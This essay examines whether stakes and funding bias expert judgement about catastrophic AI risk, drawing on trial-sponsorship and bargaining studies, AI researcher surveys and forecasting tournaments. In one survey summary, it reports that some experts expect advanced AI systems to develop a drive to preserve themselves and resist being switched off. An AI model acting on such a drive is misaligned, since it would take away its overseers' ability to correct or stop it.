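1. Covariation with stake. If interest shapes opinion, people with different stakes should differ in their opinions even when they have similar training and have seen similar evidence. It would count against the explanation if the difference disappeared once investigators compared like with like. Warners and sceptics may disagree because they have seen different data or trust different methods.

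2. Size of stake. An engineer with $10 million in company shares should lean further towards the convenient conclusion than a colleague with $10,000. Finding that the two lean equally, or that the colleague leans further, would count against the idea that the shares matter. It would not rule out an all-or-nothing interest, such as the wish to keep a job, so the critic has to say in advance which pattern she expects.

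3. Random assignment. Experimenters can give people a stake by lot and then show everyone the same evidence. Since chance decides who gets the stake, selection cannot explain any difference that follows. If a large experiment found no difference, that would be strong evidence that a stake of that kind and size does not bias judgement. It would be weaker evidence about a fortune in shares that someone has held for ten years.

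4. Timing. A stake cannot have created a belief that came before it, as Amodei's worries in 2013 came before Anthropic. But Ylikoski notes that functional explanations concern why something persists, not how it began, so a critic can still claim that the stake sustained the belief. That claim would be in doubt if people who had the same worries in 2013, and never acquired a stake, kept them just as often.

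5. Change after the interest ends. When people leave a company and sell their shares, an opinion that depended on the company should weaken. If former employees' opinions stay the same for years, this counts against the explanation, particularly if they had only been saying what their employer wanted, since they could stop at once. A sincere but biased belief might fade slowly out of habit, and someone who leaves may acquire a new interest in the same opinion, for example by writing a book about it.

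6. Private conduct. People who do not believe what they say may give themselves away in their diaries, their investments or their advice to their children. If someone says the same thing in private as in public, and acts on it when it costs him money and nobody is watching, he is probably sincere. This result counts against strategic speech but not against motivated reasoning, which is sincere.

7. Defects in the reasoning. If interest has bent someone's reasoning, competent opponents should be able to find mistakes in it, and most of the mistakes should favour the convenient conclusion. It would count against the explanation if they found none, or found as many that favoured the opposite conclusion. They should also check how she treats arguments on subjects in which she has no stake. Someone who makes the same mistakes there is probably careless, and her interest need not have had anything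 to do with it.

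## How strongly do interests shape expert judgement in other fields?

Researchers in medicine, law and finance have compared experts with different stakes, and have also randomly assigned stakes to people. The effects they found range from differences of a few percentage points to near-total agreement among people paid by the same source.

### Company-funded trials

Medicine has the most data, because most reports of clinical trials state who paid for them. In 2017, Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs or medical devices with trials that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

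Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of every 100 independent trials found that the product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 company trials to find the same. Company trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their combined estimate was too uncertain to show a difference.

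Careless methods do not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company trials and other trials in how they allocated patients to treatments, and company trials were more often properly blinded, meaning that people did not know who was getting which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist of trial quality would therefore miss the bias.

The bias may enter before a trial starts, when the company decides what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Honest researchers can run such a trial perfectly without learning whether a competitor's drug works better. Bias may also enter when researchers draw their conclusions. Cochrane reports that conclusions matched results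 less often in industry-funded trials than in others.

The main weakness of this evidence is that companies choose which products to test. If they drop unpromising drugs before paying for a large trial, their trials will succeed more often even if money never influences a researcher. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The size of the effect also depends on the field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found that industry funding was associated with positive results and six did not. The effect looks larger in research on drinks. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, which found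 that the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

None of this shows that a particular company trial is wrong. In the example of 64 favourable company trials, suppose that sponsorship only ever turns unfavourable results into favourable ones. Then 50 of the 64 would have favoured the product anyway. Rejecting all 64 because of who paid for them would mostly mean rejecting results that sponsorship had not changed. Finding the other 14 would require examining the trials themselves.

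### Reviews of passive smoking

A much stronger pattern appears in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who was later an author of the Cochrane review. They collected 106 review articles and recorded whether each one concluded that passive smoking is harmful and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

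Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). After Barnes and Bero adjusted for article quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. An odds ratio exaggerates the contrast when one group is nearly unanimous. In plain percentages, authors with ties reached this conclusion about seven times as often. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 16 to 476, because only two of the reviews by authors with ties did not conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

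Reviewers do not collect new data, so both groups could draw on much the same published studies, but they differed in which ones they included and how they weighed them. Barnes and Bero could not tell whether the industry had changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies had good reason to hire as consultants scientists who already doubted the danger.

That uncertainty matters to a historian studying what the scientists were thinking, but a reader should discount their reviews heavily in either case. It still took studies of people who lived or worked with smokers to show that the reviews were wrong. The funding pattern alone could not show this, and 10 reviews reached the same mistaken conclusion without any known help from the industry.

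### Negotiators who drew a side by lot

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning interests at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew they had the same information. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what settlement they thought was fair and predicted what a real judge had awarded.

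Some students learned their role before they read the case file, and others only afterwards. Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. They also disagreed more about the case. According to a table in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), knowing their roles while reading widened the gap within a pair by about $26,000 for the fair settlement and $25,500 for the judge's award, or roughly one standard deviation each.

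Both groups had the same reason to bargain hard, so if students had only been exaggerating to get a better deal, those who learned their role late could have done it just as well. Since the early group disagreed more, the role probably affected how they understood the evidence as they read it.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely similar results. But the effects were smaller, at 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations instead of 1.09 and 0.93.

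The bias can also be reduced. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) tested ways of bringing the two sides' judgements closer together, and Spamann (2024) reports that the bias and the deadlocks disappeared when participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. An AI researcher in either camp could do the same before publishing a forecast, though this may be harder for someone who has held a position for ten years than it was for students who had held theirs for half an hour.

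Evidence from working professionals is similar but harder to interpret. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their own side, but Spamann notes that lawyers choose which side to work for. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards showed a similar bias about what was fair.

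### Debaters who came to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues studied random assignment outside the laboratory. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. Organisers of such competitions assign debaters by lot to defend or attack a motion, and the debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare.

Just before the speeches began, the debaters answered questions about relevant facts, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters had to estimate the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help the side defending the motion.

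Before the draw assigned them sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, a motion's defenders rated factual claims that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the motion's defenders would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect. When the researchers asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, the two sides hardly differed until after the debate.

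Listening to the other side for an hour did not reliably close the gaps, although debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments afterwards. The effect on factual beliefs was still 80 per cent as large the next day as it was straight after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts, but just as biased about the strength of their side's case.

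The judges at the competitions, most of them experienced debaters, expected the bias and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs. People evidently don't get rid of a bias just by knowing that it is common in their community.

Part of the explanation is that debaters spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side and then didn't correct for this. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes a similar process in professional work. An auditor who has told a client how much her firm will help it succeed can easily recall those reasons to expect success when she later reports on whether the client is likely to survive. The same could happen to an engineer who writes her company's posts about why its safety plan will work, or to a campaigner who writes speeches about extinction.

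The average effect was only about a fifth as large as in comparable laboratory studies, and it varied widely between motions. For this question, the main weakness is that the debaters held their position for at most a day and had only a competition at stake. The experiment doesn't show whether a salary and a circle of colleagues would make the effect larger over many years.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

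Unlike debaters, an industry can have reason to conceal what it knows, and people often suspect it of doing so. After American house prices collapsed in 2007, many people believed that Wall Street saw the crash coming and kept selling bad mortgages for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what mortgage professionals had done with their own homes.

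The study drew 400 middle managers from the attendee list of a 2006 conference on securitization, the business of bundling loans and selling shares in the bundles. For comparison, it used 400 analysts who covered shares of companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and had probably also earned good bonuses during the boom. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

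Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers had expected a crash. If they had, they should have sold property in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their property should then have performed better than that of the analysts and lawyers. Instead, they bought more housing during the boom, mainly of these two kinds, and their property did significantly worse. They also showed little sign of spending cautiously relative to their incomes, as people who knew those incomes would not last should have done. They sold many of their boom-time purchases during the crash, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to continue.

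The result points to distorted belief rather than concealed knowledge. A manager who secretly expected a crash had a reason to sound optimistic at work, because her pay depended on it. But she had no reason to put her own savings into a second house, since her bonus didn't depend on buying one.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have offset the risk by betting against housing shares. The managers were also unlikely to have subprime loans, so their homes are better evidence of their views on house prices in general than of their views on the riskiest borrowers. An average can also hide exceptions, and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put together mortgage securities privately called them garbage.

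The study also doesn't prove that pay caused the optimism. People who were already confident about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance, and Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers, who also worked close to the market, did better with their own homes than the managers did.

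Even so, the managers backed their optimism with their own money and were wrong. An AI engineer who puts all her savings into her employer's shares could be just as sincere and just as wrong, and so could a colleague who expects catastrophe and stops paying into a pension.

### Does it help to disclose the interest?

Journals and professional bodies usually deal with conflicts of interest by asking people to disclose them, so that readers can make allowances. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make advice worse.

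In their experiment, some students estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimators were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the estimators weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 if they were.

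The estimators discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but by less than the advisers had raised it. Disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect a discount and want to offset it, or because they feel that exaggerating is fair once the listener has been warned.

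The three researchers reported similar effects in further experiments in 2011, but the result depends on the situation. The original advisers could not avoid the conflict, and they had no reputation to protect with strangers they would never advise again. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could turn down the conflicting incentive, more of them did so if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved.

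Disclosure also helps people who study a whole field, even if it does little for someone reading a single article. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of trials only because so many trial reports listed their sponsors. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) recommend compulsory declarations for research on language-processing AI, where about 28 per cent of papers had an author with an industry affiliation.

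An AI executive who admits his stake before giving a warning or a reassurance may therefore deserve no more trust than one who doesn't mention it. His listeners may feel that they have fully corrected for his interest when they have done so only partly.

### Forecasts without an answer sheet

In most of these studies, the researchers could check judgements against a known answer: the amount of money in the jar, the sum the Texas judge had awarded, or the fall in house prices. The drug trials are less clear-cut, because Lundh and colleagues compared them with other trials and not with the drugs' true effects. But every trial measured what happened to patients, and a larger trial can show which earlier ones were misleading. Nobody has a comparable outcome for checking opinions about catastrophic risk from AI.

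Without a benchmark, a difference between groups can't show which group is biased. Suppose AI company employees put the risk at 5 per cent on average and university researchers put it at 15 per cent. The employees' shares may have lowered their estimate, a wish for attention and grants may have raised the researchers' estimate, or both or neither may have happened. In medicine, trials without company money provide a rough benchmark. A comparable group is harder to find in the AI dispute, where academics may depend on company computers, charities on worried donors and independent commentators on an audience.

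It is also clearer in medicine which conclusion an interest favours. A manufacturer gains when a trial favours its drug, whereas critics of AI companies disagree about whether alarm about catastrophic risk is good or bad for business. Anyone applying the medical results to AI has to settle that question first.

The effect of interests also varies too much between fields to give a standard discount for experts' judgements. Sponsorship had no detectable effect in half the surgical studies, while authors with tobacco ties almost always reached the industry's conclusion. Without a standard discount, people could easily apply a larger one to experts they disagree with than to those they agree with.

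Interests probably influence judgement more when a question has no known answer, because forecasters can't learn from a result that they were wrong. The debaters are weak evidence of this. Experience reduced their bias about facts that anyone could look up, but not about which side had the better case. Judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe is more like judging which side has the better case.

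Researchers could still measure part of the effect in AI experts. They could ask experts to estimate catastrophic risk, randomly assign them to argue in public that the risk is serious or that it is negligible, and ask again a month later. If the two groups' estimates moved apart, the gap would show how far arguing in public can shift an expert's estimate, though nobody could tell which group had moved closer to the truth.

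## Do AI researchers' beliefs follow their interests?

If interest shapes what AI researchers think about catastrophic risk, researchers with different employers, pay or funders should tend to have different views. Several surveys compare people by employer, which is a rough measure of interest because an engineer with a fortune in OpenAI shares and a programmer on a modest salary at an insurance company both count as "industry".

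### Industry and academia

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents their forecasts. The survey used three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent for two versions and 10 per cent for the third.

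Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median risk estimate was at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia, so concern is not confined to either group. But the two medians could still differ, and her industry group combines employees of the leading developers with those of companies that gain nothing from talk of extinction.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, and the share was similar in industry and academia (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see.

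The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 AI experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. However, the forecasts were about the progress and use of AI, not about catastrophe.

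The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* doesn't break down the experts' answers by employer. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid.

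On these figures, interest could raise someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe she does not want. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to hope for rapid progress. If that hope leads her to expect rapid progress, and she otherwise reasons like the median panellist, she will also think catastrophe more likely.

There is some evidence that people at AI companies expect faster progress than other experts do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced systems. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Murphy and colleagues also note that the heads of frontier companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert on their panel.

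Company heads have the largest stakes, so this pattern fits an interest-based explanation. It could also arise because people who expect rapid progress start AI companies, or because insiders know more.

Surveys of experts often include too few employees of frontier AI companies to support further conclusions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, of whom 102 worked at universities and only nine at those companies.

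### Familiarity with safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, divided into safety researchers, academics and industry staff. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and tested whether they knew four terms from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning.

About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but people can agree with this without thinking that the risk is high. Forty-three per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions.

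Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

People who knew less about safety research were more likely to be in the first cluster. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those familiar with the term. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

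That would be an alternative to an interest-based explanation of scepticism, but the evidence for it is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated. It therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about catastrophe, so even a few of them could produce much of this small correlation.

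The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety than people who think the subject silly. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings and one ordinary news article, and found no clear change in opinion afterwards. A few minutes of reading is much less than years of study, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

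Field's results by occupation are more directly relevant to interest. Answers ran from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
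| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff and academics gave similar answers. Industry staff were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but they were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, which we would not expect if they wanted to protect their employers from it. The larger difference was between safety researchers and everyone else. Safety researchers have an interest in the danger being real because it makes their work important, but people probably also choose this work because they already fear the danger.

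The sample is too small and too unusual to settle the matter. The averages for safety researchers are all whole numbers divided by seven, and those for industry are all whole numbers divided by 14, which suggests that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. With so few, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia on the first statement could easily be chance. Field contacted about 1,090 people and estimates that 10 per cent replied. Most were authors from one machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers who replied came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which has an interest in the subject and also paid for the survey.

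### AI Impacts and its funders

Critics have raised the same objection to AI Impacts on a larger scale. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that organisations that support effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about extinction from AI, had partly funded the project. One of them, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $345,000 grant for the survey, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

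Some critics thought the questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to participate after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

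Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, who receive $50 each to encourage participation. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing one bias and then feel obliged to introduce another.

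Her reply answers a charge of deliberate distortion better than one of sincere bias, because a researcher can write a slanted question without thinking about a donor. If money is easy to find because several donors already fear extinction, AI Impacts does not have to flatter any of them, but their fear still affects which surveys exist.

Eager participation by people committed to warning about AI risk cannot explain the survey's result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was also 5 per cent.

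This last check does not account for committed sceptics who refused to take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. She doubts the figure and thinks the effect would be small anyway.

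The effect of non-response might not be small. Ten per cent of the non-respondents would be about 1,700 people, compared with 2,778 who replied. If all 1,700 had replied and given answers below 5 per cent, the median would have been below 5 per cent too. That is an extreme assumption, but the low response rate makes it possible.

The form of a survey question may affect the answers more than who pays for the survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny number would write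 0 or 1 per cent, not 5.

Murphy and colleagues also received money from Open Philanthropy, yet they emphasize that nearly all their panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. This is evidence against the idea that the funder gets whatever answer it wants. The funder's concerns may still influence which questions researchers ask.

### Forecasters with no professional stake

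Superforecasters have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and usually have no career in AI to protect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity for several months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance.

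In a later project, published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group, who were all experts, and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. Discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

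The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. They therefore disagreed largely about how soon the danger would arrive.

Experts may see more danger than superforecasters because their careers depend on it, but they may also know more, or have become experts because they were already worried. Superforecasters have interests too, since an extreme forecast that fails could damage their reputations for caution.

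Early results on the speed of progress have favoured the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, but those of the people with careers in the subject were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that by late 2025, AI performance on benchmarks had also outpaced the near-term expectations of most forecasters on the institute's newer panel.

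By 2026 the superforecasters no longer always expected slower progress than the experts did. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters also gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public.

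An interest in an AI career cannot explain why superforecasters gave the higher estimates here. But an accident that kills 50 people is very different from extinction, so the answers do not show that superforecasters now share the experts' view of catastrophe. An expert who was right about mathematics may still be wrong about whether people can control a capable system.

### Industry money in AI research

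People who suspect that interest shapes AI research often point to how much of it companies fund. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers in leading journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

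Gnewuch and Ruas examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are minimums because they count only acknowledged funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited each other.

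Bosten and Kleinberg counted authors' employers instead of funding and found a larger industry presence in language research. In 2024, more than a third of the papers in their data had at least one author with an industry affiliation. A paper by a Google employee who received no grant would count in their study but not in Gnewuch and Ruas's.

These studies show who funds research and who cites it, but not what the researchers believe about catastrophic risk or what their papers conclude about it. A researcher who worries about catastrophic risk and one who doesn't could write the same paper on machine translation for the same company. The funding figures could support a claim about bias only if someone compared the conclusions of papers about AI risk with their authors' funding, as Barnes and Bero did for reviews of passive smoking.

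The figures could still help explain how opinions spread. If researchers with industry funding mostly read each other's work, they may come to share a view of AI without any pressure from their funders. The same may be true of researchers who depend on charities concerned about extinction.

### Interest, selection or knowledge

Suppose a large survey did find more fear of catastrophe at frontier companies than at universities. The companies' employees might have changed their views because of their stake, been worried before they joined, or known something that academics do not. In the interviews about automating AI research, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to reserve more of the most capable systems for their own use. If they are right, insiders' knowledge will increasingly differ from outsiders', and the two groups' opinions may differ for that reason alone.

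Selection can produce large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 per cent before anyone had spoken, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The surveys used slightly different wording and took place more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably exists because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

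Professional training can also affect which evidence people find convincing. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI* and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on human subjects less. The survey did not cover catastrophe, but differences in training could also lead engineers and philosophers to disagree about it even if both had the same stake.

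A panel study could help separate these explanations by following the same people as they change jobs. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a version of this for publications, which would compare researchers' work before and after they join industry. To study beliefs, investigators would have to start with researchers who have not yet chosen an employer, such as final-year doctoral students, and ask them every year to estimate catastrophic risk. They would also need to record job offers, pay, shares, grants and access to unreleased systems.

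The following invented results show how the comparison would work.

| Average estimate of catastrophic risk | Before choosing a job | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined a frontier company | 8% | 12% |
| People who stayed in academia | 5% | 6% |

After three years, the groups differ by six percentage points. A single survey at that time would reveal only this gap. The earlier answers show that the groups already differed by three points before anyone took a job, so selection explains half the gap. The other three points arose because the company employees' estimates rose by four points while the academics' rose by one.

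Those three points could come from interest or from knowledge. To find out which, the investigators could show some of the academics the internal test results the employees had seen. If this raised the academics' estimates by two points, knowledge would probably explain two of the three, leaving one for interest, the influence of colleagues and anything else that changes when someone joins a company. The investigators would find it harder to show the academics everything an employee learns from three years of daily work.

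Investigators could test whether financial stakes affect beliefs by comparing people in the same job who own different amounts of stock, and by asking them again after they leave and sell their shares. Recording job offers would also help, because people who turned down an offer from a frontier company are a better comparison group for its employees than people who never applied.

The same study could test whether donors influence researchers who warn of catastrophic risk. Many charities rank grant applications and fund those above a certain score. Applicants just above and just below that score should be similar, so if the successful ones became more worried over the next few years and the unsuccessful ones did not, the grant would be a likely cause. The same comparison among applicants for a company's research grants could test whether its money makes people less worried.

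AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of its 2024 survey. The respondents are not all the same people each time, so comparing averages from different years cannot show whether anyone changed their mind after taking a job. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is closer to what is needed because the institute surveys the same experts repeatedly and already includes people from industry and academia. The organisers could add questions about shares and funding, but the panel has 339 experts, and few of them are likely to change employers in any one year. The organisers would probably have to recruit many more people or wait a long time for an answer.

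## Do the companies' warnings fit the marketing explanation?

Critics explain the AI companies' warnings as marketing, which doesn't require anyone at the companies to be frightened. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster "generate press and impress investors". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets insiders' talk of extinction as a claim that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment.

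Surveys have not settled what causes AI researchers' beliefs, but the public record can still fit some explanations better than others. Three are worth comparing:

- Insincere marketing: company leaders do not think catastrophe is a serious possibility, and warn of it to attract customers, investors or favourable rules.
- Motivated belief: the leaders are sincere, but they would be less worried if worry did not suit them, for instance by making their work seem important.
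- Evidence-driven belief: their worry comes from arguments and from what AI systems have done, and would fade if the evidence changed. They could still be mistaken.

More than one of the three explanations may apply to the same executive. He might believe the risk is 5 per cent, partly because he likes to feel important, but tell an audience it is 20 per cent. Still, the explanations lead us to expect different things.

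### Older warnings and companies that disagree

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in *Science* in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the one they really want, because they may be unable to intervene once the machine is running. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

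None of these men had an AI company to promote. The AI industry didn't invent the story of extinction by AI, though Prospect describes it as "imposed by the AI industry itself". Companies could still have adopted an old story because it was useful, so the dates are weak evidence about what today's executives believe. But the idea persuaded people with nothing to sell, which is a little more likely if the arguments for it are good.

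The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, who has since resigned from Nvidia, called predictions like Jacob Coxon's "completely false", according to Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026). TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees "capture and centralized control" as the biggest danger. Their opinions are evidence against the idea that the whole industry shares a marketing motive.

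A critic can narrow the marketing explanation to claim that fear helps only a company that presents itself as the careful one. This version fits Anthropic well but OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's leaders have also warned of extinction, though their company has built its brand less around caution.

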